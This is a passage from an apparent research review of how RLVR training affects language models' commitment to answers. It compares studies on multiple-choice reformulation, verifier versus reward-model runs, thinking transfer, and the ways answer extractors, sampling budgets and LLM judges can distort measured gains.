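Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems. They used GRPO and rewarded the models for choosing the right option. They also developed ReVeL, a method that rewrites such questions without options, and trained other copies of the models on the rewritten questions. ReVeL rewrites a question with a numerical answer to ask for the number and its unit, and turns a question that depends on its options into a list of statements to mark true or false. The table gives average accuracy over four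 benchmarks, with the option-free questions also rewritten using ReVeL.

| Training | 3B, options | 3B, no options | 7B, options | 7B, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice and ViRL's own open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

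Training on multiple-choice questions raised both models' accuracy by about 4 points when options were given. Without options, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the smaller model and 3.8 in the larger one. Most of the larger model's loss came from MMMU and MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by 6.6 points on each. In a separate test on questions that needed no rewriting, three of the four losses were below 1 point and the fourth was 4.3. Accuracy without options consistently fell, but often only slightly, and the comparison doesn't show how much the losses would vary between training runs.

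One of their examples suggests how the harm could arise. Asked for an actress's date of birth, with seven dates to choose from, a model wrote that someone from New Zealand was unlikely to have a birthday in mid-June or mid-July because those dates are "close to the New Year". After more reasoning like this, it picked the right date, which would earn the full reward. If a model guessed at random among the seven dates, a group of eight responses would include at least one correct answer about 71% of the time, and GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Without options, the model would almost never guess the exact date, so training on the question would rarely change the model.

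The benefit of the rewritten questions is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. On EMMA, a benchmark of physics and chemistry questions with images, the smaller model's score rose from 5.7% to 18.6%, but half of the rewritten items ask for a list of true-or-false verdicts, a format the model had practised in training. Practice with that format can't explain the whole benefit, though, because the model also gained 4 to 5 points on each of the other three benchmarks.

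Rewriting a question without its options can also reveal information about the answer. One original question asks what Goya was doing when he created a certain work, and its options include exile in England and study in Rome. The rewritten version asks what "professional position" he held, which rules out both.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* reports the favourable result. Its method, VMR-RLVR, uses about 20,000 preference examples, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The model sees the prompt and both responses, in random order, and answers A or B. The reward is 1 for choosing the better response and 0 for choosing the worse one.

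In preliminary runs on these choices alone, the model's responses became very short, as one might expect when the reward depends only on a letter. The researchers therefore added a second objective, with a weight of 0.1, in which a reward model scored the model's full responses to about 1,000 ordinary prompts. They compared the resulting model with one trained using only the reward model, on about 20,000 prompts. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following.

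| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The benchmarks influence the average unequally because their scales differ. The best score on one was 8.85, while others run to 100. AlpacaEval alone accounts for almost half of the first model's 3.29-point advantage over the reward-model run. The first model's responses were about as long as that run's, so a judge's preference for long responses is unlikely to explain the gain. The extra preference data also doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, since DPO on the same pairs reached only 33.77. The paper doesn't report benchmark scores for the choices alone or for the small reward-model objective alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

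The second objective may be the main reason for the opposite results. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding ViRL's own open questions to the multiple-choice training turned the larger model's 3.8-point loss into a 1-point gain. Those questions also added training data, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the harm appeared when models were trained only to choose among options, and the finished version of VMR-RLVR never trained a model that way.

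The options also differ in content. In ViRL, an option is the answer itself, so the model can pick it by elimination without doing the work needed to answer the question without options. In VMR-RLVR, the options are two complete responses, and a model that learns to tell good ones from bad may be able to use that skill when it writes. The reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns this. In a published example from training on choices alone, the model wrote that the first of two descriptions of how to make herbal tea was better, then answered B, the second.

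The two studies also measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could produce a known answer, while most of the VMR-RLVR benchmarks use a language model to judge the quality of a response. A model could become worse at recalling a date and better at writing a poem, so both results could be right. The starting models may matter too. Two of the three models in the VMR-RLVR study already reasoned at length. The third, an ordinary model that did not, gained only 0.5 points over the reward-model run. Both Qwen2.5-VL models are also ordinary in this sense.

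Neither study labelled responses for commitment. The lower option-free scores after multiple-choice training could reflect more confident errors, more abstention, or answers in a form that the extractor misread. VMR-RLVR makes the model choose between two responses, with no option to declare a tie even when they are equally good. That could encourage definite verdicts on other requests, but a higher AlpacaEval score wouldn't show whether it does, because a judge might prefer either a confident recommendation of the new web page or a careful list of conditions.

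A more informative experiment would train four copies of one model, two on short-answer options and two on pairs of complete responses. One copy of each kind would also have a small share of ordinary prompts in its training data. Researchers would then give all four copies the same factual questions and open-ended requests, and label whether each response commits to an answer.

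## Training runs that change only the prompts or only the reward

The studies of released models don't control for the reward. Yin and colleagues did so by training copies of one base model with the same optimiser and varying where the prompts came from and what scored the responses. Their experiment shows how training on checkable answers affects open-ended work, and how much of that effect depends on the verifier. Because they tested the trained models on whole benchmarks rather than matched pairs, it can't show whether a model treats two versions of one problem differently.

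### Three sources of prompts, two kinds of reward

The main base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and no post-training. Each of the main runs used 5,000 prompts. The mathematics prompts are problems with one right answer, such as finding the probability that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 makes an odd number. The web prompts also have reference answers but cover many subjects, and they include physics problems about friction. The chat prompts have no reference answer. In one, the user asks for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and in another, a teacher who needs a science project offers to send more information first.

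A verifier or a reward model could score the mathematics and web prompts, but only a reward model could score the chat prompts. Scoring the chat prompts with a verifier would first require something like the multiple-choice rewriting in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*.

The table shows results on one mathematics test and two open-ended ones. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, compares each response with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for length. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and compares each response with one by an older GPT-4. Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge for both.

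| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web, verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Both verifier runs scored far higher than the base model on open-ended requests, which is evidence against the idea that training on right answers does general damage to this kind of work. Both still scored well below the chat run, whose AlpacaEval score was about twice that of the mathematics run with a verifier. A chat run with only 1,000 prompts and a quarter of the training steps scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the run with 5,000 web prompts and a verifier.

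The mathematics scores hardly depended on the prompts or the reward. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet the chat run scored within a point of the mathematics run with a verifier. Much of the gain on MATH500 therefore seems to come from drawing out abilities the base model already had.

The choice of reward mattered more when the prompts were more varied. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points when training used mathematics prompts and by 12.7 when it used web prompts. The gain was probably smaller for mathematics because correct solutions to the same problem don't differ much, so a reward model adds little information once the answer is right.

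The 4.4-point difference is not very reliable. It was 1.0 point after 5 passes through the prompts and 1.1 after 10. Yin and colleagues repeated one run, on a mix of mathematics and chat prompts, with a second random seed, and its AlpacaEval score changed by 1.5 points. The other differences in the table also come from single runs, but most are far too large for variation of that size to explain.

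### Learning to respond like an assistant

Much of the improvement over the base model comes from finishing responses within the token limit, rather than from better advice or judgement. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with the verifier. An unfinished response will usually lose to GPT-4's, so any training that teaches the model to finish in time should raise its score.

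The timing of the gains also suggests this. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the verifier-trained model already scored 75.6% on MATH500, but its AlpacaEval score was 3.0%, slightly below the base model's. After five passes, its AlpacaEval score was 27.2%. Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each run learns the response format. A team that stopped after one pass could have reported that RLVR slightly harmed open-ended responses and missed the large benefit that appeared by the fifth.

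Starting from an existing assistant removes most of this problem. Yin and colleagues applied four of the same training setups to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.6% | 20.8% | 26.0% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8% | 23.3% | 27.2% |
| Web, verifier | 42.6% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8% | 29.9% | 31.4% |
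| Chat, reward model | 47.2% | 35.1% | 45.9% |

Training with a verifier barely changed the open-ended scores. RLVR again did no general harm, but the large benefit disappeared. The mathematics gains were also small, so the training may have changed this model less. Training on mathematics prompts with the reward model still raised AlpacaEval by 9.1 points, compared with 2.5 with the verifier.

Size does not explain the contrast between the Qwen and Llama models. With Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no post-training and is twice the size of the first model, RLVR on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 14.2% to 35.6%, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 63.6%.

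### Shorter responses after RLVR

After the two verifier runs on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AlpacaEval responses averaged 434 to 440 tokens, down from 668. The reward-model run on the same mathematics prompts produced even shorter responses, averaging 400 tokens. The drop after the verifier runs looks like the habit of stopping as soon as something resembles a final answer, but something about the mathematics prompts must be enough to shorten responses, whichever reward the training uses. The reward mattered on web prompts, where the reward-model run averaged 528 tokens. The chat run averaged 729, slightly more than the base model.

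Some of the decrease may also come from responses that ran on too long before training. On Arena-Hard, mathematics RLVR lowered the mean length from 1,444 tokens to 861 but raised the median from 613 to 734. If we count each response that hit the limit as 4,096 tokens, the average length of the other responses grew from about 530 tokens to about 750. The effect may be smaller on AlpacaEval, because Yin and colleagues sampled those responses partly at random. On Arena-Hard the model always took its most likely next token, which makes it more prone to repeating itself until it reaches the limit.

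A preference for long or heavily formatted responses doesn't explain the chat run's lead. Arena-Hard's statistical correction for length and formatting, called style control, lowered the scores of the runs that included chat prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but left the ranking unchanged. The run on chat prompts alone still scored about 77%.

### Verifier and reward model in sequence

Developers often train one model with both rewards, so the order could matter. Yin and colleagues tried four two-stage runs, in which the second stage started from the final checkpoint of the first:

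| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Web, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0% | 50.1% | 81.6% |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Chat, reward model | Web, verifier | 79.6% | 60.4% | 78.7% |

The run that went from chat to mathematics comes closest to supporting the worry that RLVR weakens chat ability. After training on checkable mathematics, a model that already handled conversation well fell from 61.2% to 52.2% on AlpacaEval, though its Arena-Hard score rose by 0.8 points. A second stage that used a verifier on web prompts lowered each score by less than a point, so the verifier alone doesn't seem to be responsible for the AlpacaEval drop.

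Yin and colleagues attribute the loss to the mathematics prompts, which is plausible. To test this, they would need to rerun the second stage on the same prompts with a reward model instead of the verifier. If the AlpacaEval score again fell by 9 points, the prompts would be the cause, but if it stayed near 61%, the cause would be the verifier.

The opposite order also had a drawback. Chat training alone brought the base model to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, but mathematics RLVR followed by chat training brought it to only 48.8%. The two-stage model scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, however. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether RLVR left any lasting disadvantage, and each order was run only once.

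Training on both kinds of prompt was a reasonable compromise. When a reward model scored all responses, a run on mixed mathematics and chat prompts reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. Without the length correction, its AlpacaEval win rate was 68.1%, almost the same as the chat run's 68.8%. In another mixed run, a verifier scored responses to web prompts and a reward model scored responses to chat prompts. That run reached 43.6% on AlpacaEval, but it differed from the first in both prompts and reward, so the lower score can't be attributed to the verifier.

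### A second judge

A judge may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model, which would inflate the results of models trained with that reward model. Yin and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again. Each cell gives the original judge's figure first and Gemini's second.

| Prompts and reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9% / 8.9% | 64.2% / 32.8% |
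| Web, verifier | 35.1% / 11.4% | 65.9% / 32.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2% / 21.9% | 79.4% / 40.5% |

Gemini gave much lower scores overall but still rated the chat run higher. On AlpacaEval, the chat run's lead over the mathematics run shrank from 31 points to 13 but only from about 1.31 to 1.05 in log-odds, so most of the drop in points comes from Gemini's harsher scoring. On Arena-Hard, the lead halved in points and more than halved in log-odds, so the size of the reward model's advantage there depends a good deal on the judge.

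Gemini did not judge the base model, so the claim that RLVR improves open-ended responses at all depends on the first judge's scores. Mathematics RLVR added 25.6 points on AlpacaEval by those scores, but it can have added at most 8.9 points by Gemini's, since the base model couldn't have scored below zero.

### Passing the thinking to another model

In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) examined a model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before its response. Their Cross-Generation method has one model write the thinking and another write the response. If a weak model does much better with a strong model's thinking, that thinking must contain something useful. They found that the thinking was much less useful on the general requests in AlpacaEval than on competition mathematics. They conclude that training on checkable tasks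 is not enough and that models also need training on general questions.

*RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA* used released Qwen3 models of different sizes for its main comparison, rather than one model before and after RLVR. These models differ in much more than their exposure to a verifier, so the comparison cannot support a claim as strong as the title.

This test also favors mathematics, because the thinking on a mathematics problem usually contains the final answer, which even a weak model can copy. For a request for advice, the second model still has to choose what to include and write it well. Good thinking would probably help less with advice, even if RLVR had improved the thinking equally for both kinds of task.

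Li, Pang and Yu examined this link more closely by sampling eight pieces of thinking per question and eight responses from each piece. On mathematics, responses that shared the same thinking were nearly always all right or all wrong, with an average of only 4.7% of the eight in the minority. This number alone doesn't prove that the thinking decided the result, because it would also be low if the model solved almost every problem regardless of the thinking. That explanation is less likely because they used only the hardest level of the MATH collection.

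For general questions they used ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields, and scored responses with a reward model. Here they divided the variation between pieces of thinking by the variation between responses to the same piece:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{thinking}}}{\sigma_{\text{answer}}}.$$

For the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, this ratio was most often about 0.65. Some of that is noise. Even if the thinking had no effect, averages of eight responses would vary by about $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$ times as much as single responses. Removing this noise leaves a ratio of

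$$\sqrt{0.65^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 0.55,$$

which means that the thinking accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in scores. The rest arises while the model writes the response. The mathematics and ExpertQA figures use different measures, though, so they don't show exactly how much weaker the link is.

### Training the thinking first

Training directly on general questions with a reward model raised scores but hardly improved the thinking. On ExpertQA, GRPO raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average reward from 0.1842 to 0.2182. When Li, Pang and Yu gave the trained model's thinking to the untrained model, its reward was only 0.1849. By this measure, better thinking alone accounted for about 2% of the gain.

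The proposed remedy, START (Separated Thinking And Response Training), has two phases. In the first, the reward still depends on the final response, but the updates use only the words of the thinking. The second phase trains both the thinking and the response. The final model's average reward was 0.2201, and its responses won 59% of comparisons against the model trained with plain GRPO. When the untrained model wrote the response from START's thinking, the average reward was 0.1876 and the win rate was 68%.

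These improvements are modest. The win rates are consistent with a test set of 157 questions, which would give the 59% figure a 95% interval of about 52% to 67%. Even with START, the new thinking alone accounted for less than a tenth of the total rise in reward. START also improved results with a second training algorithm and a second set of prompts, so the benefit probably isn't due to chance in a single run.

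A result from the first phase bears more directly on transfer. In that phase, the updates came only from the model's thinking. Li, Pang and Yu then had the trained model write responses from the untrained model's thinking, and the reward rose by 0.0055. That was more than the 0.0046 gained when the untrained model wrote responses from the trained model's thinking. Training on the thinking had also changed the responses, because a model uses the same parameters for both. This shows that a model can change in a part of its output that received no direct training. It doesn't show that a habit spreads from exam questions to advice, because the training questions were themselves general ones.

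Li, Pang and Yu also found that the thinking included guesses about the user's identity or needs 55% of the time after plain GRPO and 90% of the time after START. For the question "What are the fundamental rights of the accused?", the START model planned an explanation suitable for a student or someone interested in law.

Considering the audience is sensible, but the count doesn't show how the model used its guess about the reader. The response might include a question for the user, state the assumption, or be written for the guessed reader without mentioning the guess. The rights of the accused also depend on the country, which the question doesn't name, so a model could consider its reader carefully and still pick a legal system without stating that choice.

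### Response quality and commitment

A preference win rate doesn't show how often a model commits. To see why, let $c$ be the commitment rate, $w_C$ the win rate of the responses that commit and $w_N$ the win rate of the rest. The overall win rate is then

$$W = c\,w_C + (1-c)\,w_N.$$

Suppose one trained model commits on 62% of open-ended requests and wins with 65% of those responses and 52% of the others. A second model commits on only 30%, and wins with 53% of those responses and 63% of the others. Both have an overall win rate of about 60%, so AlpacaEval would rank them as equals, although the first commits about twice as often.

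The win rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to commitment, such as better facts, clearer sentences or finishing the response. Mathematics RLVR could therefore have raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.3% to 29.9% while making the model commit more often, less often or as often as before. A lower score doesn't imply more commitment either, since the 9-point loss after the second stage on mathematics might come from duller writing.

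AlpacaEval's choice of requests adds to the uncertainty. Its 805 instructions include creative writing, help with code and requests for information, and many of these deserve a definite answer. Even to count directly how often a model commits to an answer, people would first have to decide which requests support a definite one.

Length is also an unreliable measure of whether a response commits to an answer. A short question like "Which part of Hong Kong will you be visiting?" commits to nothing, while a long essay can argue for a single hotel.

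### Matched pairs on the same checkpoints

The two mathematics runs by Yin and colleagues would suit the paired design because they used the same 5,000 prompts in the same order and differed only in the reward. A team could test both trained models and their starting model on matched pairs. The difference in commitment between the two trained models on the open-ended versions would estimate the effect of the verifier relative to the reward model used in the other run. Repeating the comparison with the two web runs would show whether the effect depends on the subjects in the training prompts.

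The base model is an awkward starting point because many of its responses never finish. These responses should have their own label. Otherwise, one that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit could be labeled as avoiding commitment. The Llama runs mostly avoid this problem because they started from an assistant model, and they also include both rewards on the mathematics prompts. However, RLVR changed that model only slightly, so any effect on commitment might be small.

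A better test might start from the chat-trained Qwen model and add a second stage of training on mathematics. Yin and colleagues have already done this with the verifier, but not with a reward model. Judging by their other runs, the reward-model run would take about three hours on one machine with eight GPUs. It would help to explain the 9-point fall on AlpacaEval.

The chat run would be a poor control for the verifier because its prompts alone could make the model commit less often. About 4% of them come from FalseQA, a collection of questions with false premises, and others, like the teacher's, can reasonably be answered with a question. The reward model could also tend to score responses that commit higher or lower than those that don't. Researchers could check this before training by having it score two equally well-written responses to each open-ended request, one that commits and one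 that doesn't.

Repeating the runs would be practical, since five mathematics runs with each reward would take about 28 hours on the same machine. Whether five would be enough depends on how much commitment varies between runs. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the team would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points between the rewards. If it were 10 points, the difference would have to be about 20 points. Chang and colleagues found even greater variation in whether models followed a formatting instruction.

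For models that write separate thinking, Cross-Generation could also help show whether the change occurs in the thinking or afterward. Researchers would have the models from before and after RLVR each write responses from both models' thinking, and measure the commitment rate for all four combinations. Suppose commitment on open-ended requests rose from 30% to 62%. If the old model committed 34% of the time when given the new thinking, and the new model committed 58% of the time when given the old thinking, most of the change would have occurred in the step from thinking to response. Such a model might still write in its thinking that a ladder's length is missing, as s1.1 did, and then leave that doubt out of its response.

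## How answer format, length and graders can distort the comparison

To measure a commitment rate, a grader (a program, a model or a person) reads each response and decides whether it settles on one answer. If training changes how responses look, a grader that relies on appearance can report a change in commitment that never happened, or miss a real one. The best measurements of this problem come from studies of accuracy, where grading errors are easier to see because the right answer is known.

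### The same answer in a different place

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gave 500 school science questions from the multiple-choice test ARC-Challenge to Qwen2.5-7B and to a version of it trained with RLVR on mathematics, taken from the public model set SimpleRL-Zoo. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ends by stating that the correct answer is B, 5 m/s, and the trained model ends with B in an answer box. Both are right, but a grading method that extracts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

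Lyu therefore scored the same stored responses twice. The reported gain is the rise in accuracy according to an extractor copied from public code. The second score comes from a fixed extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer from either model, whether it is in a box or in the text. If these two gains are $g_{\text{rep}}$ and $g_{\text{fix}}$, then

$$\text{format gain} = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

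On the ARC-Challenge questions, the reported gain was 30.6 points and the fixed extractor found 9.8. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Other extractors gave different results again on the same responses:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
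| Qwen2.5-Math | A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line that starts with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points probably overstates the difference between the two models. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the right answer in 43 of those 56. When language models graded the responses to a sample of 80 questions, the base and trained models both scored 90%.

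Lyu repeated the comparison on three multiple-choice tests with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In the 46 comparisons with a clear reported gain, scores rose by an average of 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so format accounted for 82% of the pooled gain. That share was 77% when language models read 2,720 of the responses without knowing the right answers or which model wrote them. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose to use box-reading extractors on these tests, so 82% is not an estimate for any published result. The share was only 56% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text.

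The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, another RLVR recipe. The format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. This base model already boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked to, and the trained model boxed only 14.8% when not asked, so training changed presentation much less. Lyu had decided beforehand that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Because there was only one such pair, the cause could equally be the training recipe or the base model.

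No one read the responses in Lyu's study, but Chang and colleagues used human labels. After RLVR on school arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 64.3 points under an extractor that accepted only the requested format. People who read a sample of the responses put the rise in correct answers at 2 to 5 points. That estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from −27 to +30), but the lower end of the interval for the gap between the two gains is still at least 34 points.

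### A formatting habit that carried over

Lyu's study also documents a real case of transfer. Outside mathematics, 26.6% of the base models' readable responses contained an answer box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. These figures pool two prompts. With the one that asked for a box, the rates were 45.4% for the base models and 69.5% for the trained models.

The other prompt did not mention a box, but the trained models in the four main pairs still used one in 54.8% of their responses to it. The comparable rate for the base models can only be estimated. The pooled figures imply rates of about 8% for the base models and 47% for the trained ones, if both prompts contributed equally. In two of the four pairs, however, the default instructions in the model's template still called for a box, so some of the boxed answers were due to those instructions.

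The training rewarded answers to mathematics problems, but the habit of boxing answers also appeared on questions from other subjects. This habit affects how an answer is presented, not whether the model commits to one. The 26.6% and 58.3% cover only responses in which the fixed extractor had found a stated answer. A team that counted boxes as commitment would therefore see a rise of about 32 points, as large as the one in the invented case of 200 pairs, even though all of these responses stated an answer.

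The language models that read Lyu's sample came closer to measuring commitment, because they were told to report no answer if a response settled on no option or on several. Based on the published counts, about 94% of the base models' responses and 97% of the trained models' settled on one option. The two groups contain somewhat different mixes of questions, so the 3-point difference may mean little. High rates are also to be expected on questions with one right answer, like the checkable version in a pair.

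The opposite error is also possible. In a small trial with Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed extractor found an answer in 80 of the base model's 100 responses but in only 53 of the trained model's. Measured accuracy therefore fell by 19 points, although the trained model was right slightly more often when the extractor found an answer (75.5% against 73.8%). A team that counted responses with no extracted answer as uncommitted would report a 27-point fall in commitment, which could hide a real rise.

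An answer extractor that accepts loose patterns can also hide a rise in how often a model commits to an answer. Lyu tried one in an early trial that accepted, for example, any word after an equals sign. It found an answer where there was none in 10.0% of the base model's responses and 4.2% of the trained model's. In a paired test, errors like these would make the model look more committed before training than it was.

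### Abstentions, sampling budgets and familiar problems

Tu and colleagues' counts of unanswered questions for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 need checking for the same reason. Such a count falls when a model stops abstaining, but also when it starts putting its answers where the extractor can detect them. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a different extraction rule would change the totals.

In Lyu's early trial, the share of responses with no readable answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, fell from 45% before RLVR to 24% after it. Where the extractor could read an answer, accuracy was almost the same before and after (55.8% and 56.7%). Most of the 12.4-point accuracy gain under the fixed extractor therefore came from giving readable answers more often. It is hard to tell whether the model became more willing to commit to an answer or just finished more of its responses within the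 1,024-token limit.

When a model starts answering questions it used to decline, plain accuracy makes the change look like an improvement in knowledge. Suppose a model attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 right. After training it attempts all 1,000, gets the same 80 right and adds 60 correct answers among the 600 new attempts. Its accuracy rises from 8% to 14%, while its wrong answers rise from 320 to 860. Tu and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the questions that both models attempted. This was 17.4% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant and 17.1% for a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, although the first left 2,492 questions unattempted and the second left 63.

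Unequal sampling budgets can also distort a comparison. Tu and colleagues retested released RLVR models with one verifier, one family of prompts and matched decoding budgets, and averaged scores over 32 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9%, compared with 46.7% in its own report. STILL-3-1.5B fell from 39.3% to 31.5% and Polaris-7B from 72.6% to 66.5%, while DAPO-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%.

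Across all 14 of these comparisons, the new score was lower in eight and higher in six, and it fell by about 2 points on average. The competition has only 30 problems, and Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and decoding settings alone can move a score on it by 3 to 5 points. The comparisons cover only the trained models, so they show how much a score depends on the test conditions but not how much of each model's gain over its starting point would remain under the new conditions.

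In a paired test, the danger is a rule that counts a request as committed if any of several responses commits. A model that commits in 30% of its responses would, with four independent responses per request, commit at least once on

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

of them. A team that took one response per request before training and four afterward would report a huge rise from a model that had not changed.

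Problems that a model has seen before can also distort the comparison. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80% of each problem and checked whether they could still produce the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so on 58.0% of the problems in MATH-500, an older public test, but on none from a 2025 competition. A small Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%. These results suggest that the Qwen model had seen many of the older problems, though the competition problems are also much harder, which would lower its score even if it had memorised nothing.

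When a model gives an answer it remembers, that counts as a commitment, as in the train-and-car problem that s1.1 failed. Comparing the model before and after RLVR removes only part of this effect, because RLVR could make the model more likely to give remembered answers, which would look like a general increase in commitment.

### When a judge's errors are unequal

Most teams would use an LLM judge to label responses to the open-ended versions. AbstentionBench used a small Llama model, which matched human labels 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which matched the human labels 89% of the time but made different errors. The Llama judge missed 17% of the abstentions, and its published precision implies that it wrongly labelled about 9% of the other responses as abstentions. For GPT-4o, these rates were 23% and about 2%.

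Let $c$ be the true commitment rate, $a$ the share of committed responses that the judge labels as uncommitted, and $m$ the share of uncommitted responses that it labels as committed. The measured rate is then

$$\hat{c} = c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,m.$$

If a model commits on 30% of requests, the measured rate would be about 39% with the Llama judge's error rates and about 45% with GPT-4o's. A team that switched from the Llama judge to GPT-4o between checkpoints could report a 6-point rise even if the model hadn't changed.

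If the grader's error rates are the same everywhere, they cannot make two equal rates look different. They do shrink real differences, multiplying them by $1-a-m$, which is about 0.74 for the Llama judge. In the invented case, the 50-point gap between versions before training would appear as 37 points, and the 32-point rise on open-ended requests would appear as 24.

False gaps appear when the judge handles one version better than the other. Suppose that a model commits in 90% of its responses to both versions, and that the judge mislabels 4% of responses to the checkable version but 20% of those to the open-ended one, where commitment is harder to recognise. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is still 88%. The measured rates are

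$$0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.04 = 86.8\%$$

for the checkable version and

$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 74.0\%$$

for the open-ended one. The judge has created a gap of almost 13 points, and a single accuracy figure gives no hint of it.

If these error rates and the true rates stay the same during training, the false gap is the same at both checkpoints and cancels out of the change. A judge whose errors change with the model's style is a more serious problem. Suppose the true rate on open-ended requests is 30% both before and after RLVR, and the judge misses 5% of commitments each time. Before training, it mistakes 10% of uncommitted responses for committed ones. After training, responses end in a box or a bold line, and it mistakes 30% of the uncommitted ones. The measured rate rises from 35.5% to 49.5%, a false increase of 14 points. Chang and colleagues express the same relation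 for accuracy, where the gap between the measured gain and the true gain equals the change in the reader's net bias.

A control run helps only if both rewards change the style of the model's answers in the same way. A verifier that requires a boxed answer trains the model to box its answers, while a reward model may favour paragraphs and headings. The judge's errors would then differ between the two runs, and the team could mistake that difference for an effect of the verifier on commitment.

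The check on AbstentionBench's judge does not rule out errors of this kind. It used about 150 responses, so the 88% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. All the responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, and none came from the mathematics and science sets. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether a model should abstain on the question. Although the prompt included a warning that this label could be wrong, the label may still have led the judge to make different errors on answerable and unanswerable versions.

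The judge's errors would have to differ greatly between models to create the drops of 20 and 28 points in the two reasoning models' recall. But a slight shift in those errors could account for the drops of 1 and 2 points during Tülu 3's RLVR stage.

### Length, bold endings and decisive prose

Some teams might count hedging words such as "may" or "depends" instead of using judges. The result then depends on response length, which fell from 668 tokens to about 440 in the verifier runs by Yin and colleagues. If hedging words occur independently at a rate of one per 200 tokens, about 4% of 668-token responses contain none, compared with 11% of 440-token responses. Commitment, measured as the share of responses without hedging words, would appear to nearly triple even though the model hedged at the same rate per token.

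A token limit can cut off a response's recommendation, making it look uncommitted, or cut off its conditions, making it look more committed. Truncation does not explain Lyu's result on boxes, because the difference was larger (34.7% against 81.9%) on questions where neither model reached the limit.

The ending of a response can also be misleading. A response about the web page might say that the company should switch only if the new design costs nothing, then end with "Switch to the new design" in bold. A reader who looks mainly at the last line would call this a commitment, even though the full response makes the recommendation conditional. A boxed answer can also be an abstention, such as "not enough data".

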